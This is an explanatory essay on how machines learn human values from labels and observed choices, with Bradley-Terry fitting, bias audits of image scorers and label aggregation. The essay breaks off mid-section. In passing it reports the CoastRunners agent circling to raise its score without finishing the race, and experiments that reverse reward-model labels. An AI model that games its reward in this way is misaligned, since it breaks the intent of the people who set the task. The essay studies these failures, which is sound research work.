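# Learning Human Values from Labelled Examples and Observed Choices, and What Both Methods Take from Prior Human Judgment

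## The two methods and the argument about them

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine infers what people value from evidence about them, so that nobody has to write those values down as rules. Such rules are easy to get wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) retells the case of a program that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Its designers trained it to maximize its score, which was a poor measure of what they wanted, and it drove in endless circles, scoring well but never finishing the race.

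Researchers have mostly used two methods to teach machines human values. In the first, people judge examples and a machine learns to predict their judgments. In the second, called inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes what people choose and searches for values that would explain the choices. Both methods seem to need people who already value things, so a sceptic can argue that people supplied whatever values the machine learns.

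### One editor, two records

Suppose a magazine editor picks photographs, and her publisher wants a program that can find the ones she would print among the thousands that arrive each month. A rulebook won't work because she chooses by taste, which is the ability to tell better from worse where no written rule or test settles the matter. But there are two records of her taste. Some years ago she scored 2,000 photographs from 1 to 10. And for every past issue, the archive holds the forty pictures that were on her desk and records which six she printed.

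Each score is a label, meaning a judgment attached to an example. (A label can also be a comparison, such as "the heron is better than the bridge".) If $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ the score she gave it, the program looks for a function $f$ whose predictions come close to her scores, for instance by making this sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Then it applies $f$ to pictures she has never seen. Chatbot developers do something similar on a far larger scale, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model predicts annotators will prefer.

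The back issues are a different sort of evidence from the editor's scores, which directly answered a question about quality. She printed the heron to fill page 14, so her opinion of it has to be inferred from that choice. The usual terms for this distinction come from economics, where a preference is the favouring of one option over another. AI Safety Book's *Preferences* separates the preferences people express from "revealed" preferences, which an observer infers from their choices, and "idealized" preferences, which they would have with perfect information and judgment. The editor's scores are expressed preferences, and her selections give revealed ones. The two may disagree because people's actions, as IEAI (2026) points out, may not reflect what they actually desire; the editor may have run the mayor's portrait, for example, because the publisher is friends with the mayor.

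Both records also lack detail. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues argue in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* that the ratings, likes and clicks from which companies have long learned people's preferences capture what a user chose but not why.

### Reward, policy and two kinds of value function

The program's task of inferring the editor's taste from back issues can be described in terms from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, such as what the editor would print an hour before deadline or with the publisher watching. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with some of the editor's behaviour and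 looks for the reward function she was pursuing. The result is only a set of numbers. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that rewards learned from people generally have no explicit link to any specific human value or ethical principle.

"Value function" has two easily confused meanings. The broad one, which matters for the argument, is a rule for rating how good each option or outcome is by someone's standards. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats this as a psychological fact about a person. He writes $V(o)$ for how the person would judge outcome $o$ if they came across it, so the function covers things they have never thought about, including, in the editor's case, photographs that nobody has taken yet.

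Reinforcement learning researchers use "value" more narrowly, to mean the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Suppose that in June the editor has a picture of a regatta, which she would rate 7, and a picture of a volcano, which she would rate 9. The regatta picture will be stale by July, but the volcano picture will still be a 9. The best other picture she expects for July is a 4. If she prints the volcano now, she gets $9 + 4 = 13$ over two months. If she prints the regatta now and the volcano in July, she gets $7 + 9 = 16$. Printing the regatta first therefore has the higher value, even though the volcano has the higher immediate reward, so a sensible editor would print the regatta first.

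A program that saw only the June issue might conclude that she likes boats more than volcanoes. De Font-Reaulx has a medical version of this. Miriam gets a flu shot, and a program using inverse reinforcement learning infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid the flu. His own formula keeps the two apart:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and each Impact term is the difference she believes it makes to another outcome $x_i$ that she cares about. For Miriam, $r(\text{vaccinated})$ is about zero, and nearly all the value comes from the sum.

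### The argument

With those terms in place, the sceptic's argument runs as follows.

1. A learner trained on labels is right or wrong only by the labels, and the labels record people's evaluations.
2. Inferring values from choices assumes that the choosers have values, and assumes how those values lead to choices. Nobody can read either assumption off the choices themselves.
3. People had a value function before anyone applied the method.
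4. Neither method contains a standard for correcting that function.

Therefore both methods recover or extend human values, and neither originates or justifies them.

This argument is a reconstruction from pieces scattered through the literature, and no one author seems to have put them together in this form. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) comes closest, treating learning from human rankings and inverse reinforcement learning as cases of one mistake. Spizzirri argues that every method that learns from data works from records of what people chose, ranked, corrected or said they preferred, and that such records cannot establish what anyone ought to choose. But he argues for a different conclusion, that a fixed specification of values, one that has stopped updating, will not keep a powerful system aligned. He relies partly on claims about conflicts between values and about changing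 circumstances, which the four premises do not require.

A single picture illustrates Premise 1. The editor gave a foggy bridge a 3. If the program predicts 8, it has made an error, even if a visitor from a rival magazine would also have said 8. The training data contains nothing else that could correct her rating. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers who treat labels this way assume that each person has a preference about the answer in front of them, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining many people's labels recovers the true signal when they disagree.

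With the back issues, the program has no scores to match, and premise 2 is about what it must assume instead. It must assume that the editor was after something, and it needs a rule connecting what she was after with what she did. She might always print the best six of the forty, usually do so but slip when tired, or grab whatever is on top of the pile. Under each rule, the program would infer a different taste from the same back issues. De Font-Reaulx writes that methods of this sort assume the person acts effectively to get what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies a slightly looser version as one of the main theses behind current alignment work, namely that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of preferences. Assumptions about what someone values, or about what counts as a mistake on their part, are called normative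 assumptions when nobody can deduce them from behaviour.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, but *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) states most of it. Its Assumption 1 reads, in full, "Human preferences and goals exist." Some behavioural economists doubt even that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Premise 3 also includes a condition about timing, since the editor's taste had to exist before the scoring session for there to be anything to record.

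Suppose the editor is fond of sunsets and scores them two points too high. A program that learns from her scores will overrate sunsets too, and another 2,000 scores will only make it reproduce her error more exactly. Someone can recognize the error only with a view about sunsets that came from somewhere other than her scores. Premise 4 generalizes this point, and Gabriel comes close to stating it. He argues that studying what people do or believe cannot show what anyone ought to do, because the people "could be mistaken", and so learning from existing choices is not enough to make an AI ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) traces the problem to an ambiguity in the word "values": observation can establish what people value, but not, without further premises, what is worth valuing.

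The conclusion contains two claims that rest on different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the other. The first is that the methods do not originate values. This is supposed to follow from the first three premises, because the values were already in the people and the learner got them from there. The second is that the methods do not justify values, which depends on premise 4.

"Extend" also accepts that a machine could infer what someone wants from other things they care about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably cares about things like staying healthy. *What is ambitious value learning?* goes further and describes a project in which an AI learns what humans care about and then pursues it more capably than humans can. Both claims are compatible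 with the argument, because a program that picked the editor's kind of picture more reliably than she does herself would still be working from her taste.

### Three ways of depending on people

"People put the values in" can mean at least three things. A method can depend on people for data, when it learns from what they produce; for the standard, when their judgment defines the correct answer; and for justification, when their endorsement is the only reason to accept the result. All three usually hold in the editor's case, so they are easy to confuse, but small changes to the case can make some hold without the others.

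Suppose she had scored her 2,000 photographs for sharpness. A program could learn sharpness from her scores, but an optical instrument can measure it too, and where her scores differ from the instrument's measurements, her scores are wrong. The program needs her scores as data, but its accuracy can be judged without them.

A program could instead use neither the scores nor the back issues and rank pictures by contrast and by how much of the frame the main subject fills. It would learn nothing from the publisher, but she would still check the ranking against what she would print. She would supply the standard but no training data. Labels can also be produced without a human annotator. *The New Associationism* (2026) explains that a trivial transformation of the raw data will sometimes do this. For example, someone could blank out a corner of every photograph and use the missing corner as the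 label. IEAI reports that developers also train models on preferences generated by language models. Premise 1 is about labels that record people's evaluations, so it does not cover the missing corners.

The justification for the program's choices can also have a different source from the standard that defines the right answer. Suppose the magazine runs a page on telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and the program's task is to choose the picture the editor would choose. Her judgment sets the standard. But if readers who use the page stop picking death caps, that is a reason to accept the program's choices, even if she comes to dislike every picture on the page. Or suppose the house rule is to print the sharpest picture, as measured by an instrument. Neither the data nor the standard then comes from the editor, but if the only reason for the rule is that she wants it, the justification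 still depends on her.

Research on "taste" in AI shows why it matters which kind of dependence on human judgment is meant. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark tests the experimental part but not the choice of problem. A model receives a fixed research problem and plans experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and the benchmark measures the model's taste by how little computing it needs to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. A model can beat the human experts because they serve as a baseline, and the score on the task determines who did better.

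*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) is about that choice. Braverman writes that now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking. AI can help them explore and evaluate, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Humans are the reference point in his account, so it makes no sense to say a machine could outperform them at this, just as a program meant to match the editor's taste could not outperform the editor. On his view, neither a better theorem prover nor a better score on TasteVal would change this.

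### Why it matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel divides it into a technical part, how to get values into a system reliably, and a normative part, which values to put there. If the argument is sound, the two methods belong to the technical part, and improving them won't settle which values a system should have. When a system learns its values from people, those values can be no better founded than the judgments it learned from. The program's picks are well founded if the editor's taste is good, but if she has spent twenty years passing over photographers she has never heard of, the program will pass over them too, and it will be scored as accurate for reproducing her prejudice.

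The human judgments these methods learn from can also be less reliable than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in two datasets of human ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Someone had to decide whether those annotators belonged in the data, since the learning method does not make that decision.

One way to get from facts about people to a conclusion about what machines should do is to add a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grants that the conclusion would then follow. But the premise is itself a value judgment, which no record of behaviour supplies. The paper also argues that it is a bad one, because most people's behaviour includes a small but significant amount of cheating, and machines that copied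 it would do harm. To leave the cheating out, someone has to decide which behaviour to exclude. Gabriel asks which moral expert an AI should learn from, and whether the data should include everyone's behaviour or exclude that of plainly unethical people. The magazine's publisher answered questions like these by hiring the editor, before there was any program to train.

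## Learning taste from examples that people have labelled

Building a program that scores photographs as the magazine editor would takes four steps. Someone collects her judgments, software turns each picture into a list of numbers, a learning algorithm fits a function from those numbers to her judgments, and someone tests the function on pictures the algorithm hasn't seen. Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument, which is about the whole process, is that the labels are the only standard for whether the program is right or wrong, and that they record what people think is good.

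### Fitting scores

The editor's scores are the labels here, but labels don't have to be answers to a direct question. Citations, for example, can serve as labels for scientific papers. The algorithm also needs each picture as numbers it can calculate with. Raw pixel values are a poor choice, because two photos of the same heron taken a step apart differ in nearly every pixel. Most systems instead pass each picture through a large network already trained for another purpose. A popular one is CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. It turns each picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and pictures of similar things tend to get similar vectors.

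The simplest function to fit is a weighted sum. If $z(x)$ is the vector for photograph $x$, the program predicts

$$f(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

and the algorithm looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Suppose the current weights give 5 to the foggy bridge, which the editor scored 3, and 8 to the heron, which she scored 9. The errors are 2 and 1, their squares are 4 and 1, and the total is 5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to bring that total down across all the pictures at once. Squaring makes large misses expensive: one miss of four points costs as much as sixteen misses of one point.

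A function with enough adjustable weights could memorize the 2,000 scores. So the programmer sets aside, say, 400 of them, fits the function on the other 1,600, and checks its predictions on the 400. If they come close, the function has found a pattern that extends to new pictures. But this held-out test can't detect bad taste in the scores, because the same editor gave all 2,000.

### Fitting comparisons

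The editor's 7 on Monday might be a 6 on Friday, and another editor's 7 might mean something else entirely. Many projects avoid the problem by asking which of two pictures is better. To learn from the answers they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each picture gets a hidden score $r$, and the probability that someone picks A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

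If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is $1/(1+0.37)$, or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

To fit the scores, the algorithm gives each comparison a penalty of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the program gave to the choice the person made. If the program scores the heron 1 point above the bridge, the penalty is 0.31 when the editor picks the heron and 1.31 when she picks the bridge. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for either/or outcomes, applied to differences in score.

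The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The sensible way to check such a model is therefore to measure how often it picks the winner in pairs it wasn't trained on.

The formula also assumes that the choice between two pictures doesn't depend on which other pictures are on the desk. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption often fails. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides, gives the example of a scientist who has already reviewed two similar papers and so is less interested in a third. The editor might likewise pick the heron over the bridge unless she has already put a heron on the cover.

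### From a scorer to a generator

A trained scorer can serve as a reward model, as it does for chatbots. In the usual procedure, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) summarizes before proposing a shortcut, the developer tunes a generator to get high scores without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. In symbols, the developer looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximizes

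$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's outputs $y$. The second measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Without the second term, training would push the generator towards anything that scores well, including outputs unlike any that raters judged.

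The scores can also be used to choose training pairs. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied programs that fill in missing parts of images. For each gap they generated 16 candidates, scored them with a reward model, and trained the generator to favour the top candidate over the bottom one. Nobody looked at these pairs, but the reward models that scored them had been trained on people's judgments of other images, some made years earlier.

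### Reversing every label

Suppose a prankster replaces every score $y$ in the editor's files with $11 - y$. Her 9 for the heron becomes a 2, and her 3 for the bridge becomes an 8. The programmer doesn't know about the change and retrains the program.

If $f$ was the best fit to the original scores, $11 - f$ is the best fit to the reversed ones, because each error has the same size as before:

$$\big((11 - f(x)) - (11 - y)\big)^2 = \big(f(x) - y\big)^2$$

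The same thing happens with comparisons. If we swap the winner and loser in every pair, flipping the sign of every $r$ gives exactly the same penalties as before. A program that predicted 80% of held-out pairs correctly now predicts 80% of the reversed held-out pairs correctly. It has learned the opposite taste, but the programmer can't tell from the training error or the test result that anything is wrong.

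The symmetry is exact only if the algorithm can represent the reversed function as easily as the original. A weighted sum can, and so can a network whose last step is a weighted sum. Real training runs also start from networks that already have leanings, but these do little to prevent the networks from learning reversed labels. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, retrained strong reward models on 1,000 pairs with reversed labels. The models came to favour the worse answer in most held-out pairs, while losing only about five points on a general benchmark.

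Something similar happened by accident during the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), when a programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the term that keeps the generator close to its starting point. With both signs flipped, the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to get the lowest possible score. Its developers could tell the output was bad by reading it, and described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

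Partial reversals are harder to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped a random share of the labels in a standard set of chatbot comparisons and trained reward models on the result. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, one of the models still got more than 61% of pairs right, and it fell to chance only when half the labels were swapped, which makes the dataset useless. By the symmetry above, swapping more than half would teach the opposite taste increasingly well, until a completely reversed dataset was as informative as the original.

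Reversing the labels can't by itself show that there is anything special about taste, because the same thing works with any labels. If someone swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout a set of animal photographs, the learner will call poodles cats and score very well on held-out photographs with the same swapped labels. Nobody concludes from this that the difference between cats and dogs is a matter of human valuation.

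Premise 1 needs care. Training uses only the labels, but a vet or a DNA test could still show that the reversed animal classifier was wrong, and an optical instrument could do the same for the editor's sharpness scores if they were reversed. Reversed scores for her taste in pictures could be checked only against another judgment of taste, hers or someone else's. So "right or wrong only by the labels" fairly describes a learner of taste if "the labels" includes other judgments that people could have given, but it is too strong for labels about matters that someone can check independently.

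### What the learner adds

How well a system learns people's taste also depends on its features, meaning its ways of describing what is in a picture. It can't learn what the editor thinks of fog, for example, if it can't tell fog from a dirty lens. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a widely used image scorer and tried different networks for turning pictures into vectors, using the same training data. The scorer predicted 63.5% of held-out human choices with CLIP and 76.9% with a larger network that handles both images and text. The people and their labels were the same, so the extra 13 points came from better features.

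The program also interpolates between examples. The editor scored pictures of herons and pictures of fog but never a heron in fog, and the program can combine what it learned from both to score one. Most of its practical value comes from this ability, because the publisher wants help with new pictures.

*Aligning to Illusions* trained a model on purely random labels and found that its scores followed the length of the answer. A trained scorer can therefore have leanings that come from its architecture or earlier training as well as from the labels. This slightly weakens the claim that everything in the scorer comes from people, but such leanings are unlikely to be a good source of values, because a network's default preference for longer answers is no reason to think they are better.

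What the learner can't find in the features is which end of the scale is up. CLIP's vector may well register that a picture is foggy. Whether fog is worth two extra points or two fewer has to come from somewhere else. (CLIP did learn from captions, and people write "beautiful" under some pictures and not others, so its features may already lean towards common taste. But people wrote the captions.)

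Ma and colleagues also trained a separate scorer of the same kind on each of three older collections of human choices. Each scorer beat the other two on the test set from its own collection. For instance, the scorer trained on choices by users of a picture-making website correctly predicted 70.6% of held-out choices from that site, while the other two each predicted 64.4%. The collections contain different pictures as well as different people, so taste doesn't explain the whole gap, but we would expect such a gap if scorers learn the preferences of particular crowds.

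### One man's aesthetic scorer

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces how the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor came about, which makes the predictor a good case for finding out whose taste a scorer reflects. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to produce open datasets, built the predictor on his own. It takes a picture's CLIP vector and predicts how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used it to pick about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 from a much larger collection, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection.

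The predictor learned from 428,632 images in three collections.

| Collection | Images | Who gave the scores | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an online photography contest | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.48 |

The averages in the last column obscure a large difference between the collections. A typical contest photograph has a couple of hundred votes, while a typical picture in the other two collections has one. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. The scores also measure different things, because contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, while the other raters said how much they liked a picture on its own. Photographs entered under gloomy themes like fear tended to get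 lower marks, so a program trained to treat those marks as a measure of general quality may learn to give frightening pictures low scores.

Schuhmann then compared what the candidate designs produced and picked a simple model because it "worked best just from visual inspection". He included each collection once because of what he called his "subjective taste". It's hard to see what else he could have done. Held-out error can be used to find the model that best fits a given mix of labels, but not to choose the mix. That choice depends on someone's preference among the results, in this case Schuhmann's alone.

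To see what the predictor had learned, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 images reached 6.5, the threshold for high quality that they and many other researchers use. Of those, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and the printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige accounted for 55. The threshold excluded all of the museum's 13,269 Egyptian images, 13,054 Islamic images, and 6,191 images from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

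These figures need careful interpretation. Much of the museum's collection is three-dimensional, and a catalogue photograph of a pot on a grey background may score badly because the photograph is dull. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, which a simple preference for Western art would not explain. The results from WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly modern Western works, largely avoid the problem of photographed objects. There the predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, and to 1 of 762 by Picasso. No work by Dalí or Warhol scored that high, nor did any of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

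Taylor and colleagues connect these leanings to the training data, which was mostly photographs, rated mostly by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The explanation is plausible, but it rests only on a resemblance between the training data and the predictor's scores. Nobody has tested it by retraining the predictor with many admirers of abstract art among the raters and checking whether Picasso's scores go up.

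The 1 in 762 result for Picasso may not be a mistake, because the predictor may be matching its raters perfectly well. A critic who calls the result wrong has to appeal to the judgment of other people, such as art historians or museum visitors, or to their own. Ma and colleagues, who considered using the predictor to choose photographs for their own project, corrected its raters' judgments with new ones. They found that the predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, decided that this might not reflect what people like, and trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images.

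### HPSv3 and *The Scream*

Ma and colleagues collected labels much more carefully than Schuhmann had. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. To qualify, annotators had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair in the main collection. Of these pairs, the team trained only on those where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. They also added choices from other sources, including users of the image generator Midjourney. The resulting scorer, HPSv3, agreed with human rankings of image generators better than any of its rivals.

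The team wrote that, because preference is subjective, it imposed no fixed standard on its annotators. But the entrance exam marked by artists and the 95% rule are both standards. The 95% rule leaves out any picture that a sizeable minority loved and everyone else disliked.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied how this affects unconventional art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, whereas polished AI-generated pictures can score 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put human art tenth out of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of image generators.

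The comparison is weaker than it looks, because HPSv3 scores a picture together with a text description, and annotators only compared pictures made for the same description. If the scorer gave ten extra points to every picture with a certain description, it would fit the labels equally well. The labels therefore don't determine how *The Scream* under one description should compare with a glossy landscape under another.

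Other tests by Guo and colleagues don't have this problem, because they score two pictures under one description. They gathered 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain or odd exposure, and wrote a description of each that asked for the effect. They also had a generator make a clean picture of the same subject from a description that left the effect out. Then they scored both pictures against the description that asked for the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average. Taken at face value, a gap that size in the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters would choose the clean picture more than 99 times in 100.

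In a similar test with AI-generated pictures, HPSv3 chose the picture that matched an intentionally unattractive description only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, chose correctly 91% of the time, so such requests are probably not too hard to recognize. Training on preferences seems to have taught HPSv3 to give unattractive pictures low scores even when people had asked for them.

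Guo and colleagues argue that such scorers do what their makers promised, which is to identify pictures that most people find pleasing. The mistake, in their view, is to treat that as a universal standard. Their criticism restates premise 1 from the critics' side. HPSv3 accurately matches the labels of the people its makers chose, but it does badly for someone who deliberately asks for a blurry photograph.

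### Biases nobody asked for

Several audits from 2026 examined whether these scorers, whose raters were supposed to judge pictures, had also learned judgments about the people in the pictures.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted an image generator's random starting noise step by step to raise the finished picture's score. If a scorer measured only quality, the person in the picture should stay roughly the same. With two popular scorers, more than 80% of images of Black people changed so that a classifier labelled the person White. With PickScore, which was trained on website users' choices, the share of sexualized images rose by 19% for women and 7% for men.

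Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one bias from the raters to the generator. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in every set were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be about equal in image quality, people ranked the face they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image fidelity and quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

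The researchers then altered faces one attribute at a time and recorded the scores. In four of five scorers trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the attribute most closely tied to the score. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters had received instructions that put the least weight on personal taste. The controls, CLIP and the LAION predictor, showed no such pattern. The researchers also prompted a generator with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its output to raise its score from one of the scorers. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

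This supports premise 1 but complicates its second half. The labels did record people's evaluations, but not all of them were evaluations of what the instructions asked about, and a learner cannot separate a rater's view of the picture from their view of the face. Mannering and colleagues could largely remove the link afterwards with a mathematical correction, but only because they had already decided that attractiveness should not count.

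*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, changing nothing else. The LAION predictor and PickScore scored the unaltered photographs at or near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Changing the lightness of the background lowered it about as much, so the drop seems to reflect the editing more than a preference for a skin colour. The LAION predictor had seemed to favour darker skin strongly on AI-generated faces, but on real photographs the effect reversed direction and was about six and a half times smaller.

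Xu's result is a good reason to distrust audits that use only artificial faces, as much of the work in this area does. It doesn't overturn the other findings. A small shift in skin lightness doesn't change hair or facial features, and Xu says the study neither confirms nor refutes what Abdel Magid and colleagues found about racial categories. Another scorer, HPSv2, still showed a modest lean towards lighter skin on real faces. The attractiveness effect persisted in real photographs. In two collections, HPSv3's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.35 with how attractive people had judged the faces.

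### What happens when the raters disagree

So far the editor has been the only judge, but most real scorers learn from many people's scores. Suppose ten people score a picture of an abandoned swimming pool. Five give it 2 and five give it 10. The single number with the smallest total squared error is the average, 6, which nobody gave. A picture of a pleasant beach that all ten scored 6 gets the same label. A program trained on these labels can't distinguish a picture that divides people from one they all find middling.

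The AVA dataset includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the AVA paper reports that the photographs with the widest spread tended to be unconventional. Taylor and colleagues point out that training the LAION predictor on average scores discarded this information.

With comparisons the pooling is less obvious and odder. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if a developer pools many people's comparisons and fits the Bradley–Terry model, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count. This is an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the options it could face:

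$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

An example with five editors and three pictures shows the consequences. Three editors rank the heron first, the bridge second and the volcano third. The other two rank the bridge first, the volcano second and the heron third. A majority prefers the heron to each of the other pictures, by three votes to two both times. But all five editors prefer the bridge to the volcano, so the bridge ranks first when each picture's share of the vote is averaged over its two comparisons, with 70% to the heron's 60%.

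Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, with the volcano's score set at 0, gives the heron a score of about 1.24 and the bridge about 1.55. The model then predicts that an editor will choose the bridge over the heron 58% of the time, but only 40% of the editors did. Without the volcano in the pool, the heron wins again. The editors' preferences between the heron and the bridge are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the pool includes a picture that all five thought worse than the bridge.

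Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs to know about it. If each user scored how useful the information is, the average might favour including it. In comparisons each person's choice counts the same, so the majority's mild preference wins and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average of people's scores from comparisons alone, however many there are.

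This isn't a problem if the disagreement is only noise that affects every option alike. In that case, they showed, comparisons put the options in the same order as the average score. Giving extra weight to strong feelings also has dangers, since the people with the most extreme preferences aren't always the ones a developer should cater to. But choosing between comparisons and the average score means deciding how much each person's preferences count, and a developer who fits the usual model makes that decision even if they don't notice it.

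It also means that a scorer trained on a crowd's labels may not match any one person's taste. None of the five editors would rank the pictures in the order bridge, heron, volcano. That ranking came from the editors' labels, the rule for combining them, and the choice of which pictures to include.

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single number, which would distinguish the swimming pool from the beach. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to do this on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One of the new models did so in 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the very bottom of its predicted range, and it was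 only slightly less accurate about which answers were helpful. Judging by the bottom of the range suits a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, but it would be a bad rule for an art magazine, which would never run a picture that a few people hated.

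## Learning scientific taste from citations and publication records

Suppose the magazine's publisher finds a third record, a clipping service's count of how often other magazines reprinted each photograph. Each reprint was a choice, like the choices in the archive of back issues. The editors who made these choices were filling pages, and nobody had asked them for a score. But the publisher can use the counts as if they were labels by pairing photographs, marking the more reprinted one in each pair as better, and training a program to predict the marks.

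Several teams have trained models of scientific taste on records of which papers researchers cited and which papers journals published. This work falls between the two methods because the data are choices, but the training is the kind that uses labels. The people who build the dataset turn the choices into labels by assuming that a paper is better if it is cited more or published in a better journal, and nothing in the training tests that assumption.

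### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. If $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that paper $p$ gets in year $t$, its impact is

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

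which is its expected total over all time. The better of two papers is, by definition, the one with the larger $I$. Nobody can observe that sum, so the team used the citations that papers had collected so far.

Older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations regardless of quality. The team therefore paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. This turned 2.1 million papers into 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics.

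A language model then read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, wrote out some reasoning, and answered A or B. Its reward was 1 if the answer matched the citation counts and 0 if not. The model made eight attempts at each pair, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. The instruction in the prompt was to determine "which paper has a higher citation count", with no mention of taste or quality.

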